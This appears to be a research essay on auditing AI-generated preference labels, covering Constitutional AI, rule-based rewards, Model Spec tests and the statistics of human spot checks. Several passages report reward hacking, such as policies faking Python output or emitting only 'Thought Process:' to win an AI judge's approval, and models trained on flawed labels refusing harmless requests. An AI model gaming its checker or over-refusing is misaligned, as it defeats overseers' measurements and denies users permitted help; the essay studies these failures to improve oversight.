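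In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) deliberately introduced a bias toward lists into a preference dataset. They removed every pair containing lists, then added a few pairs in which only the preferred response had a list. They tested the preference models on pairs of responses that were identical except for the list, so an unbiased model would choose the list half the time. Without the added pairs, the model chose it 51 percent of the time. This rose to 71.5 percent when the added pairs made up 0.14 percent of the data, or about 100 pairs at most, and to 77.5 percent when they made up 0.7 percent. For bold text, adding 0.7 percent raised the figure from 57.5 to 88 percent. So few pairs would change an overall agreement rate by less than one percentage point.

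This is close to a worst case, because the researchers had removed the examples that could have taught the model otherwise. But the bias did carry over to policies trained with biased preference models, making them use more lists and bold text. The effect was strongest when the preference model scored the policy's new responses throughout training. One round of this training on 20,000 prompts produced about as much bias as training on 60,000 prompts in a single batch.

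Human labels can cause the same problem. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers a shift in raters' state that raises their chance of preferring one style from 50 to 53 percent, which corresponds to a score gap of only 0.12. With a penalty weight of 0.05, the formula above would still raise that style's share of the policy's responses from 50 to about 92 percent. Length is the best-documented case. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that RLHF greatly amplifies a slight preference for longer answers. It also cites evidence that correcting for length can more than double a preference model's failures on prompts where people did want the longer answer.

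AI labels may worsen the bias toward longer answers. In an experiment from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), a model trained on GPT-4o's labels wrote answers about 200 characters longer than one trained with a simple rule under which the larger model's response was always labeled as better.

### Which systematic errors spread

Some systematic errors in labels have little effect. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, a consistent shift in the labels, which the paper treats as a calibration error, made almost no difference to accuracy, presumably because the shift wasn't tied to any feature of the responses that a model could learn to prefer.

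Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested which checker errors harm training. They trained models on arithmetic problems, where they could verify every answer, and deliberately added errors to the checker. With a correct checker, the models' accuracy rose from about 20 percent to about 90 percent. Moderate random errors slowed learning but hardly changed the final accuracy. Rejecting right answers in a certain format had a similar effect, because the models learned to avoid that format.

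Results were much worse when the checker accepted wrong answers that contained a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the models opened their answers with it and mostly kept reasoning correctly, but they stopped improving too early. When it was "python", they wrote imitation code and made up its output. According to Gupta and Joshi, final accuracy was 64.3 percent with "Certainly" and 0.6 percent with "python", compared with 85.6 percent with a correct checker.

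The size of the initial error didn't predict these outcomes. A checker that accepted near misses both above and below the right answer made the models level off. One that accepted them on only one side made fewer errors at the start but led to worse results, probably because it pushed the models steadily in one direction. Egashira and colleagues found that the outcome depended mainly on how often the policy already showed the rewarded behaviour and whether that behaviour usually went with right answers. Behaviour that went with wrong answers led to collapse if it was common, but if it was rare, it tended to die out before the policy could learn to exploit it. The made-up sources in the example above might therefore never spread if the starting policy almost never wrote them, or if they mostly appeared in answers that were bad in other ways too.

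These were deliberate faults in a simple task, but language models that judge answers have similar weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi describe a policy trained against an AI judge that tended to approve any answer that opened with a reasoning phrase. Eventually 94 percent of the policy's outputs were only the words "Thought Process:". They also cite a checker that caught 68 percent of wrong answers from weaker models but only 17 percent from stronger ones. An error rate measured before training may therefore not hold as the policy improves.

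Faults that arise naturally can be milder. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained three families of models to write code, using tests that let some faulty programs through, and found that the errors did not grow during training. But the average error rate concealed that close to half of the wrongly given reward in one run went to programs with real bugs, concentrated on tasks that the researchers could identify in advance.

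Egashira and colleagues also used the correct checker for some training steps. Using it on one step in ten removed most of the early levelling-off. With "python", the models still collapsed, but more slowly, and the researchers had to use the correct checker on every second step to prevent the collapse. Even then, the models usually kept the rewarded behaviour and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

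## Human checking in published training pipelines

In a pipeline driven by written principles, people can still write the principles, supply worked examples, choose the prompts, label a test set for the AI labeller, audit the labels it produces, and evaluate the finished model. Only the audit examines the labels that train the model. A labeller that favours made-up sources could pass a test set that contains none, and an evaluation of the finished model would reveal the problem only after training.

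The table compares four cases. Constitutional AI is the 2022 method of Bai and colleagues. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) introduced rule-based rewards, a later OpenAI method that replaces broad principles with many small yes-or-no questions. The Claude column relies on Anthropic's announcement of its 2026 constitution and on what its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, says about training data and crowd work. The last column covers tests from *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026), built to measure how well models follow OpenAI's Model Spec. These tests are not part of training.

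Researchers who describe no audit may have skipped it, or may have done one without reporting it. "None disclosed" covers both cases, while "not done" means the developer has said that it did no audit.

| Stage | Constitutional AI | Rule-based rewards | Claude in 2026 | Model Spec tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principles | Researchers wrote 16 | Researchers wrote detailed rules | Staff wrote a long document, with Claude models among the authors | Staff wrote the Spec and revised it after public input. Check of the final proposals with participants: not done |
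| Worked examples | Researchers wrote them | Part of the grader's prompts, which researchers tuned by hand | No details disclosed | Part of the Spec |
| Prompts | Crowdworkers wrote 42,496 of 182,831 red-team prompts | Automated tools selected about 6,700 | No details disclosed | Researchers reviewed all 596 |
| Human-labelled test set for the labeller | 438 comparisons and 254 conversations | 518 responses | None disclosed | Hypothetical responses for every prompt, total not disclosed |
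| Audit of the labels produced | None disclosed | Labels for prompts compared with human ones. For scores given to responses, none disclosed | None disclosed | None disclosed |
| Evaluation of the finished model | Crowdworkers made 18,409 comparisons | Researchers classified 1,059 responses | Crowd workers, automated audits and outside testers | GPT-5 Thinking grades every response |

### Principles and worked examples

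Bai and colleagues wrote their principles themselves, for research purposes, and thought that a larger group of stakeholders should later redo them. When the AI labeller reasoned before choosing, they first showed it six worked examples they had also written, each with a conversation, two responses, a short argument and a verdict. In one, a user asks about the weakest points of the human body, and the argument is for the response that says less about how to attack them. The labeller therefore received a few human judgments about harm, although the training data contained no human harm labels.

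The researchers inserted a randomly drawn principle into each example but left the argument and verdict unchanged. In one example, the verdict favours an outline for an essay on the Roman Empire because the outline follows the user's formatting instructions. The labeller might have seen that verdict paired with a principle about racism, or with the one about Martin Luther King Jr. and Mahatma Gandhi. Such examples could have taught the labeller to pick the generally better answer regardless of the principle.

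Mu and colleagues object that a principle such as "choose the response that is less harmful" leaves the labeller to decide what harm is. People with vague instructions have the same problem. When the researchers asked annotators to rank responses to users who mentioned self-harm, some favoured responses that gave a US suicide hotline number, which does not help users in other countries.

Their alternative starts with a policy that specifies which requests a model should refuse and in what style. The researchers break the policy into propositions, such as "the response contains a short apology" or "the response criticises the user's request". A grader language model estimates the probability that each proposition is true of a response. Written rules then rank the possible combinations of propositions. If the model should refuse a request, a brief apology with a plain refusal ranks above a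 judgmental refusal, and both rank above a response with disallowed content.

The grader's estimates become part of the reward during reinforcement learning:

R_total = R_help + Σᵢ wᵢφᵢ

R_help is the score from a preference model trained on human helpfulness labels, each φᵢ is a probability from the grader, and each wᵢ is a weight. To set the weights, the researchers had a model write four responses of deliberately different quality to each of about 6,700 prompts. They then adjusted the weights so that, as far as possible, a response the rules ranked higher scored at least one point higher. Human judgment enters this step through the rules, since no person ranks the responses. Fitting the weights takes a few minutes on a laptop because there are only about 20 for each type of request.

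Many more people write the documents that guide current models. Anyone at OpenAI can propose changes to the Model Spec, dozens of staff have contributed text, and several departments approve the final version, according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). Anthropic sought comments on its constitution from outside experts and from earlier versions of Claude. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) also lists "several Claude models" among its authors, so even this first stage is no longer entirely human.

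The form of the principles affects how easy a label is to check. With a short list, a reviewer can check whether the label follows the principle the labeller received. In its current constitution, Anthropic instead explains its reasons and asks Claude to use judgment. The company acknowledges that specific rules can make a model's actions "more predictable, transparent, and testable", and it keeps some for the highest-stakes cases. In other cases, two careful reviewers could read the constitution differently without either being obviously wrong.

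### Public opinion of the principles

Developers can also ask the public whether the principles are good. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each read 5 to 20 prompts on topics where people's values differ, ranked four responses to each prompt, and explained their choices. GPT-5 Thinking matched the participants' rankings about 80 percent of the time when it applied the Model Spec. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI does not report how often participants agreed with one another, so the 80 percent figure cannot be compared with the rate of agreement between people.

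OpenAI used the disagreements to revise the Spec in two ways. In the automated approach, a language model looked for patterns in the disagreements, proposed changes, and kept those that brought its rankings closer to the public's. In the manual approach, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals, which a model checked against the participants' explanations. The researcher inferred from one conversation that people wanted a model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated approach had missed. The manual approach would be impractical with a much larger public because a researcher couldn't read all the responses.

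A disagreement can mean that people dislike what the Spec requires or that the model has misinterpreted it. OpenAI separated changes of principle from clarifications, in which people wanted what the Spec was already meant to require but its wording allowed another reading. Staff who knew the intended reading took part in the internal review of the proposed changes, but OpenAI says they could not have done the same at the earlier stage, which needed hundreds of thousands of rankings. The people best able to recognise a misreading therefore did not see most of the rankings behind the proposals. OpenAI also says it did not take the final proposals back to the participants.

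People's explanations contain information that their choices lack. Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Preferences*, give the example of a user who writes, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" Both responses politely ask what this means, and the annotator preferred the longer one. The annotator's written reason was that the shorter response sounded dismissive because it asked the user to rephrase "in English". Someone who saw only the label might infer a principle about detail rather than tone. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *CoVal*, used participants' explicit criteria to score responses, and found that the scores predicted human rankings that had not been used to derive the scores.

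Bell and colleagues generated a constitution from the written reasons in HelpSteer2. A language model rewrote the reasons as general principles, an algorithm grouped similar ones, and a model summarised each group. The researchers then selected the summaries that best predicted people's choices. They applied a similar process to general statements about how AI should behave, because concerns such as privacy and safety seldom come up when people compare answers to everyday questions. An older method, inverse constitutional AI, infers principles from the choices alone.

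In a survey of 101 people, participants preferred the constitution based on reasons and values to one made with the older method, both for themselves and for governing AI in general. They also found it more coherent, morally grounded and pluralistic. Participants judged the principles, which language models had largely written, but not the labels an AI produces by applying them.

However, approving a principle doesn't determine which response it favours. Participants might all endorse a principle about being open and considerate, and a labeller might then apply it by always choosing the longer response. The survey would not detect this, because nobody in it compared the labeller's choices with what participants thought the principle meant. The survey also can't show how the principles will change a model. When Bell and colleagues trained a model with each constitution, the two models scored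 about the same on standard benchmarks. The researchers saw more emphasis on ethics, safety and non-discrimination in the answers of the model trained with the preferred constitution, but this was their own qualitative reading.

### Prompts and the labeller's test set

For the reinforcement learning stage of Constitutional AI, Bai and colleagues added 491,142 machine-written red-team prompts, which reduced the share of prompts written by people from 23 percent in the labelling stage to about 6 percent. The model that wrote the added prompts imitated examples, so a kind of harm that the crowdworkers never thought of is probably rare throughout the data. If the labeller misjudges requests involving such a harm, few examples in its labels or the policy's training could reveal the error.

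Mu and colleagues used automated tools to select their prompts and to decide whether the model should comply with each one, refuse it briefly, or decline with sympathy. Human annotators had sorted the same prompts for a comparison model. Their labels matched 85 percent of the automatic labels for compliance, 90 percent of those for brief refusals and 96 percent of those for sympathetic ones. Weighted by the number of prompts, overall agreement was about 88 percent, with about 800 disagreements among 6,751 prompts.

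These labels determine which behaviour earns a reward. If the automatic label wrongly marks a request as one to comply with, even a perfect grader will reward the policy for answering it when it should have refused. Mu and colleagues kept the automatic labels for their method and do not report reviewing the disagreements, so it is unclear how many of the 800 were the tools' mistakes and how many were the annotators'.

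Their most thorough human check came earlier, when they developed the grader. The researchers labelled 518 responses by hand, marking whether each proposition was true. They ran the grader on these, read its mistakes, rewrote its instructions and repeated the process. The labels served to extend the designers' own judgment, in Coyne's terms, because the people who applied the policy also understood it best. Accuracy depended heavily on the size of the grader:

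| Grader | Average accuracy on the propositions |
|---|---|
| Extra small | 43.8% |
| Small | 68.1% |
| Medium | 74.8% |
| Large | 93.6% |

The smallest grader did worse than chance on yes-or-no questions. When the researchers trained policies with each grader, the share of safe responses stayed about the same, but policies trained with weaker graders refused more harmless requests. If the researchers had measured only safety, they would have missed the difference between graders, which the 518 labels had shown before training.

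The 93.6 percent may be somewhat too high, because the researchers measured it on the set they had used for tuning, although they had assigned 167 of the responses to a test portion. It is also an average over single propositions, and a response's rank depends on several. If five propositions decided the rank and the grader erred independently on each, it would get all five right about 72 percent of the time. Real errors probably cluster, which would raise the 72 percent.

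Even so, this test set is closer to the grader's task than the 438 comparisons Bai and colleagues used in Constitutional AI. Mu and colleagues built it around their own policy, with examples of each kind of request and proposition. The Constitutional AI comparisons covered helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness in general, and did not test whether the labeller had applied the particular principle it received.

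### Audits of the labels

Neither the main text nor the appendices of the Constitutional AI paper describes an audit of the 182,831 AI labels. Bai and colleagues did inspect samples of the model's criticisms of its own answers and found many of them inaccurate or overstated, even though the rewritten answers were usually less harmful. They also read the trained models' responses and reworded some principles when the responses were too harsh. Given these checks, they may well have looked at some labels too, but they published no sample size, error rate or list of common mistakes for the labels.

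Audits are routine when the labellers are human. Mu and colleagues describe reviewing a sample of annotators' labels every week to find gaps in the instructions. For instance, they had told annotators to collect "diverse" responses and later had to explain the term and give examples. They do not describe a similar weekly review of the grader's scores during training.

There is some reason to treat the two differently. A grader doesn't tire or forget its instructions, and a correction to its prompt immediately applies to every response, while a mistake in human labelling may mean collecting the data again. But the responses it judges change as the policy learns. One checker that Gupta and Joshi cite caught 68 percent of wrong answers from weaker models and only 17 percent from stronger ones, so a grader that did well on 518 responses before training could do worse later. The grader's scores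 also go directly into the reward, so to audit it the researchers would have to save a sample of responses and scores during training.

Li and colleagues at Tencent had evaluators check AI-labelled pairs. The checks showed which types of prompt the labeller handled badly, and the researchers then changed the labelling method for maths and multiple-choice questions.

### Evaluations of the finished model

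Nearly all the human judgments of harmlessness that Bai and colleagues report collecting came after training, when crowdworkers compared the finished models. These comparisons can show that a model has become too harsh or too evasive, but not which labels or principles caused it.

An evaluation can also catch problems that an audit would miss. Mu and colleagues trained a comparison model on human safety labels, and the first version refused every harmless request in their test. The annotators may have rated each response correctly, so an auditor who checked the labels one at a time could have approved them all. But only about a third of the harmless prompts came with a refusal that the annotators had marked down, so refusals appeared as good examples three times as often as bad ones. The human safety data caused the fault even though it made up only 1 percent of the preference model's training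 set. The researchers discovered the fault after training and repaired the data by adding refusals as bad examples for harmless prompts.

They then compared the repaired model with two others. Researchers from the team, who did not know which model had written which response, judged answers to 283 harmless requests and 70 that called for a refusal:

| Safety training | Responses without disallowed content | Harmless requests not refused |
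|---|---|---|
| None, helpfulness labels only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Human safety labels | 100.0% | 84.7% |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

Rule-based rewards gave the best balance, although the model trained on human labels was the safest. The judges knew the policy well, so the test measures whether the models followed it as its writers understood it, not whether users would agree with it.

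Human judges were important here because the team's main automated test used the same grader and propositions as the training. A grader that misses a certain kind of insult would reward it in training and miss it again in the test. Mu and colleagues acknowledge this risk. They also ran three automatic safety tools on responses to 790 unsafe prompts from real users. The tools rated 69, 74 and 86 percent of the responses from the model without safety training as safe. All three ranked the models in the same order, but without human labels for these responses, there is no way to tell which percentage is most accurate. The percentages may differ partly because the tools define "unsafe" differently.

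Guo and Wolfe checked their automated grader more systematically. Their tests contain 596 prompts, each with a short note on what counts as following the Spec. People labelled hypothetical responses to each prompt as compliant or non-compliant. Where a label differed from the grader's verdict, the researchers reviewed the case to find out whether the note, the grader or the human label was wrong. This treats the human label as fallible, which few of the tests in earlier sections do. But reviewing only disagreements can't find mistakes that the person and the grader share, and Guo and Wolfe don't report how often the two agreed.

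GPT-5 Thinking graded the responses in the finished tests and had the highest compliance rate of the models tested, at 89 percent, compared with 87 percent for the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking. *SpecEval* found that some models slightly favour their own responses, so the two-point gap could be due to grader bias. Human labels for a sample of both models' real responses would show whether it is.

Claude's evaluation also relies partly on AI. Anthropic calls Opus 5 its most aligned model so far, based on an automated audit of its behaviour in which it scored particularly well on following the constitution. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations, and outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, ran others. The evaluations found faults, including that the model surprisingly often stated answers confidently when it was unsure. But if a language model both produces the labels and judges the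 result, it can misread the constitution in the same way at both stages, and the error can go undetected.

Bai and colleagues warned in 2022 that reducing the need for human feedback would make it easier to deploy systems that people had not thoroughly tested and observed.

### What is publicly unknown about current models

Anthropic can train future versions of Claude on the rankings that Claude produces using the constitution, so one version's misreading of the constitution could pass to the next. The company's announcement doesn't give the number of rankings or mention any human review of them.

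People still supply some preference data for Claude. In the system card, Anthropic writes that crowd workers help improve its models through "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". This one-sentence description does not specify whether the workers compare responses for harm or only for helpfulness, how many comparisons they make, or whether any of the comparisons are used to check Claude's own rankings. The card's alignment assessment also includes a review of training data, so the crowd workers may not be the only check.

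OpenAI publishes more about what its rules mean than about the labels used to train its models. The Model Spec, which it describes as an interface, sets out the intended behaviour and omits most of how training produces it. OpenAI says different behaviours require different training methods. In one of these, deliberative alignment, a model learns to reason about written rules and another model grades its responses against them. OpenAI also acknowledges that training can accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with the Spec, and that a model can give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons. Readers cannot learn from the Spec whether a person, a model or both judged the examples used in training.

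These disclosures don't show that current developers neglect to check their labels, since a company could have experts review thousands of AI labels every week without publishing the results. But outsiders can't currently compare developers on this point. For that, the documents would have to report the share of preference labels that come from AI, how often the labeller agrees with people on each kind of request, how many of its labels people review, and what happens when a reviewer disagrees. Mu and colleagues published several figures of this kind for a research version of their method, and a developer could do the same for a commercial model without releasing its prompts or training data.

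## How many human checks are needed and what they can detect

How many AI labels people need to check depends on what the developer wants to find out. A few hundred random checks are enough to estimate overall agreement, but finding a failure confined to a rare topic can take thousands unless the developer already knows which topic to check. Correcting a rate measured by an AI, such as how often a new policy beats an old one, requires separate estimates of two kinds of error.

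### Overall agreement

Suppose people check n randomly chosen pairs, and the AI labeller matches them on a share p. The 95 percent margin of error is about

1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n)

When agreement is near 75 percent, about 290 checks give a margin of 5 points either way, 800 give 3 points and 7,200 give 1 point. The size of the dataset hardly affects the margin. A sample of 290 gives almost the same margin for the 182,831 harmlessness pairs in Constitutional AI as for a dataset of 5,000.

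Comparing two labellers takes more checks. If one matches people on 75 percent of pairs and the other on 78 percent, a study needs about 3,100 pairs per labeller for an 80 percent chance of finding a statistically significant difference, though fewer if both judge the same pairs. Omar and colleagues recommend at least 100 items for AltRA-Test, but that minimum is for deciding whether an AI label can replace one rater's.

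### Rare failures

If a labeller makes a certain error on a share f of pairs, the chance that n random checks all miss it is (1 − f)ⁿ. For an error rate of 3 percent and 100 checks, this is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. In general, a reviewer who finds no errors in n checks can rule out only error rates above roughly 3/n.

The checks also have to be independent. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports that a test made no mistakes of one kind in 6,000 decisions, but gives the upper limit on its error rate as 6 percent. This is probably because the decisions reuse far fewer independent cases, since 48 cases without a failure would give the same limit.

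Suppose that 0.5 percent of the 182,831 pairs, or about 900, concern medication doses, and that the labeller often picks the more dangerous response. A random sample of 500 would contain two or three of these pairs, and reviewers would need to check about 600 pairs for a 95 percent chance of seeing even one. Seeing one wouldn't reveal the problem, because with overall agreement of 75 percent, reviewers would find about 125 disagreements in a sample of 500, and one or two about medication wouldn't stand out.

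Estimating agreement on medication questions to within 10 percentage points takes about 72 checked pairs on that topic. A random sample would need about 14,400 pairs to include that many. If the developer can pick out the medication questions first, about 72 checks are enough.

Developers often set the budget for human review as a percentage of the dataset, commonly 5 to 10 percent. The table shows what this gives at 75 percent agreement:

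| Pairs in the dataset | Share checked at random | Pairs checked | Margin for overall agreement | Checked pairs on a 0.5 percent topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 5% | 100 | ±8 points | 0 or 1 |
| 2,000 | 10% | 200 | ±6 points | 1 |
| 20,000 | 5% | 1,000 | ±2.6 points | 5 |
| 20,000 | 10% | 2,000 | ±1.8 points | 10 |
| 182,831 | 5% | 9,142 | ±0.9 points | 46 |
| 182,831 | 10% | 18,283 | ±0.6 points | 91 |

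A fixed percentage is a poor guide to how many labels to check. For a small dataset, 5 percent is too few checks to measure even overall agreement. For a large one, 5 percent is far more than overall agreement requires, but the margin of error on the rare topic is still about 12 points. With the same 9,142 checks, a developer could instead examine more than 120 topics at 72 pairs each.

### Choosing which pairs to check

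Sampling by topic covers only the topics that somebody thought to list. A developer can also send reviewers the pairs that the labeller was unsure about or that two labellers disagreed on. This usually finds more errors per check, but misses the errors that a labeller makes with confidence.

Suppose a labeller is wrong on 5 percent of the 9,000 pairs it is confident about and 40 percent of the 1,000 it is unsure about. Reviewers who check only the unsure pairs, but check all of them, find 400 errors and miss the 450 among the confident labels. They also measure an error rate of 40 percent, when the true rate is 8.5 percent. If they also check 200 random confident pairs, they will find about 10 errors, or 5 percent. Weighting each group's error rate by its size then gives the correct overall rate, 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 40 = 8.5 percent.

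This method works even if the labeller's confidence is badly calibrated, as long as reviewers sample at random within each group. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, tested it in simulated audits of GPT-5.5's answers to MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. With 200 checks, the typical error in the estimated accuracy was 2.5 points when each confidence group received checks in proportion to its size, and 4.6 points when every group received the same number. By the usual formula, a simple random sample of 200 would have a typical error of about 2.8 points. Grouping by confidence therefore saved few checks, and splitting the checks equally between groups gave a larger error than not grouping.

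Confidence may be even less useful for preference labellers that reason before they choose, because nearly all their raw probabilities are close to 0 or 1. Checking the items on which labellers disagree is an alternative, but it similarly misses errors that the labellers share. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) describes an audit in which language models classified the tasks in a cybersecurity benchmark in two rounds, and experts settled the 107 tasks on which the rounds disagreed. Reviewers who hadn't seen the earlier labels then checked 90 of the 1,400 tasks on which the rounds agreed and found two errors.

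Weighted by the size of each category, those two errors imply about 12 wrong labels among the 1,400. The true number could be several times higher. Both errors came from a group of 25 checks. If the other 65 checks had been a single random sample, finding no errors in them would still allow an error rate as high as 4.5 percent, or about 56 more wrong labels. The error rate is probably higher for preference labels. Ryu and colleagues' three AI judges disagreed with the human winner on 7 of the 31 pairs where the judges were unanimous.

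Some random checks are therefore necessary, however good the targeting is. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) combines AI judgments with randomised human audits of about 5, 10 or 15 percent of items (500 to 1,500 labels). In simulations, its error guarantees held even when all the judges failed on the same items, about 8 percent of the total. The guarantees depend on the random audits, and the judges' accuracy affects only how many human labels the method needs. But a developer can't tell from a valid estimate of the overall rate which items the judges got wrong.

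### Using human checks to correct labels

People can also correct the training labels they check. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, tested how far a small number of corrections can go. Their method has four steps:

1. A language model labels every pair, guided by written principles and a few examples.
2. The researchers train a preference model on these labels and calculate how far it scores each chosen response above the rejected one.
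3. People label pairs with small or negative gaps, where the AI's label conflicts with the pattern the preference model has learned. The method reverses the labels with the most negative gaps automatically.
4. The researchers train a new preference model on the human labels, which they repeat to give them more weight, and on the AI labels that look most reliable. They then go back to step 2.

With GPT-4o as the labeller, the results on HH-RLHF and the Reddit summaries were as follows. The win rates compare each trained policy with the starting model, according to Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

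| | HH-RLHF | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Share of pairs that people labelled | 6% | 7% |
| Preference accuracy, AI labels only | 74.7% | 78.8% |
| Preference accuracy after targeted review | 89.6% | 88.0% |
| Win rate, AI labels only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| Win rate, same number of random human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| Win rate, targeted review | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Win rate, human labels only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

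Randomly reviewing 6 or 7 percent of the labels barely improved accuracy, so those figures support the rule of thumb less than they seem to. Per human label, targeted review improved accuracy about 16 times as much as random review on HH-RLHF and five times as much on summaries. If a quarter of the AI labels are wrong, checking 6 percent at random corrects only 1.5 percent of the dataset.

Choosing the right pairs wasn't enough either. In a separate test on HH-RLHF, accuracy reached 87.7 percent after five rounds with the full method, but only 75.8 percent without giving human labels extra weight or leaving out doubtful AI labels. The researchers concentrated the human labels on a quarter of the dataset, so people labelled roughly a quarter of the pairs there, and the final preference model relabelled the rest.

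The accuracy figures are surprisingly high, given that Lee, Phatale and colleagues' preference models reached only 72 to 76 percent on HH-RLHF after training on its human labels. The reference labels in this experiment may therefore have been more consistent than the crowdworkers' raw choices. If so, the savings could be smaller on ordinary human data.

The method is also likely to miss systematic errors. If a labeller always prefers responses with made-up sources, the preference model learns to prefer them too and gives those pairs large positive gaps, so their labels appear to be among the most reliable. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues have people check a sample of the apparently reliable labels and recommend rewriting the principles if agreement is low. But the sample is less than 0.1 percent of the data, or at most about 180 checks in a dataset of 182,831 pairs. Those checks could reveal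 a general misunderstanding, but they would include only about one pair on a topic that makes up 0.5 percent of the data.

*AURA* (Zhang, Hung and colleagues, 2026) reports smaller gains with current models. Its method estimates which of an AI judge's choices people would agree with, sends uncertain pairs to people for checking, and uses their answers to update the estimates for similar pairs. On 2,949 comparisons of answers to coding questions, about 101 human checks raised GPT-5.4's agreement with people from 63.9 to 67.2 percent. Four standard methods that used 590 human labels all lowered agreement. For a weaker judge, Qwen2.5-7B, agreement rose from 53.7 to 77.7 percent with about 279 checks on 8,884 pairs, although the result varied by almost ten points between runs.

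Here, the method for spreading the corrections mattered much more than careful selection of the pairs to check. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, targeted checks gained 3.3 points and random ones 2.8. When the researchers removed one part of the spreading method, the system reversed more than 2,000 labels and agreement fell by at least ten points. A developer who lets software extend a few human corrections to thousands of unchecked labels therefore needs a separate random sample to check whether the labels improved.

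*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) uses human checks to limit the errors that remain in a dataset. An AI proposes each label, and the method selects which labels a person verifies. The error guarantees hold even if the confidence scores aren't calibrated, though better scores reduce the number of checks. The remaining errors could all fall on one topic even if the overall error rate is low.

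### Correcting a measured rate

Developers also use AI judges to measure rates, such as the share of a policy's responses that are harmless. The judge's errors bias these measurements, but human labels can correct this bias. The correction requires the judge's sensitivity, q₁, which is the share of good responses it accepts, and its specificity, q₀, which is the share of bad responses it rejects. For comparisons between two policies, "good" can mean that people prefer the new policy's response.

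If the true share of good responses is θ, the judge accepts q₁θ of all responses correctly and (1 − q₀)(1 − θ) wrongly. The share it reports is

p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ).

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

The Rogan–Gladen correction uses a judge's error rates to estimate the true share of good responses from the share the judge labels as good. It comes from a 1978 method for medical screening tests, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues apply it to AI judges. If a judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 and labels 60 percent of responses as good, the true share is (0.6 + 0.7 − 1)/(0.7 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.3/0.6, or 50 percent. If 50 of 100 responses are good, the judge labels 45 of those and 15 of the 50 bad ones as good, which makes 60.

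The same judge understates high rates, accepting only 84 percent of responses when 90 percent are good. It also shrinks improvements, so a real rise from 50 to 60 percent appears as a rise from 60 to 66. The correction fixes these totals, but it doesn't show which 15 of the 60 accepted responses are bad, so it can't repair labels intended for training.

Human labels are still needed to estimate sensitivity and specificity. If people label 100 good and 100 bad responses, the corrected 50 percent in the example has a margin of about 9 points either way, even if the AI judges an unlimited number of responses. A margin of 5 points either way takes about 640 human labels. Lee, Zeng and colleagues give a lower figure, about 200 labels for an interval less than 10 points wide, but this applies when the judge reports 30 percent. With these error rates, a judge would report 30 percent even if every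 response were bad, so the corrected estimate is 0 and the interval is narrower because it cannot extend below 0.

The best split of human labels between good and bad responses depends on how often the judge errs on each. Lee, Zeng and colleagues suggest starting with about 10 of each to roughly estimate both error rates, then collecting more of whichever kind adds more uncertainty. In the 30 percent case, their formula gives about four times as many bad responses as good ones.

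The correction was also tested on votes from Chatbot Arena, using 10 percent of the human labels to estimate GPT-4.1-mini's error rates. It removed nearly all the bias in six models' win rates, and the 95 percent intervals contained the true rate at least 95 percent of the time. But the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, too wide to separate models of similar quality.

### Prediction-powered inference

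Prediction-powered inference corrects the same bias by addition. The judge rates a large set of responses, and both people and the judge rate a small random sample. The estimate is the judge's average on the large set plus the average difference between the two ratings on the sample (human minus judge). If the judge's average on the large set is 60 percent and human ratings on the sample average 10 points lower than the judge's, the estimate is 50 percent. A refined version gives the judge's ratings less weight when they correlate only weakly with human ratings.

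For the judge in the example, 200 human labels give these margins around a true rate of 50 percent:

| Method | 95 percent margin |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone, without the judge | ±6.9 points |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | ±8.9 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, basic version | ±6.0 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, best weight | ±5.5 points |

The Rogan–Gladen correction does worse than ignoring the judge, as it did for all seven judges that Lee, Zeng and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena. It uses the human labels only to learn how the judge errs, and disregards the share of good responses among them. That becomes an advantage when the share changes. The next table applies corrections from a sample with 50 percent good responses to three new sets:

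| New set | True rate | Judge reports | Rogan–Gladen | Prediction-powered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same mix of responses | 50% | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| More good responses, same judge errors | 80% | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Same mix, but specificity falls to 0.5 | 50% | 70% | 67% | 60% |

Lee, Zeng and colleagues emphasise the second row, where their Rogan–Gladen estimate remains unbiased but prediction-powered inference doesn't. The third row is just as realistic during training, because a policy may learn to write bad responses that the judge accepts. Both estimates are wrong in that case, and the Rogan–Gladen estimate is further off. Fresh human labels from the new set would correct both.

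When human labels are very scarce, the estimated error rates can be implausible. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) restricts them to ranges that are plausible given the labelled data and estimates all three quantities together. This adds a little bias but reduces random variation. Applying the method separately at different levels of judge confidence reduced the mean squared error by up to about 30 percent compared with the strongest alternative, which is roughly what 40 percent more human labels would achieve.

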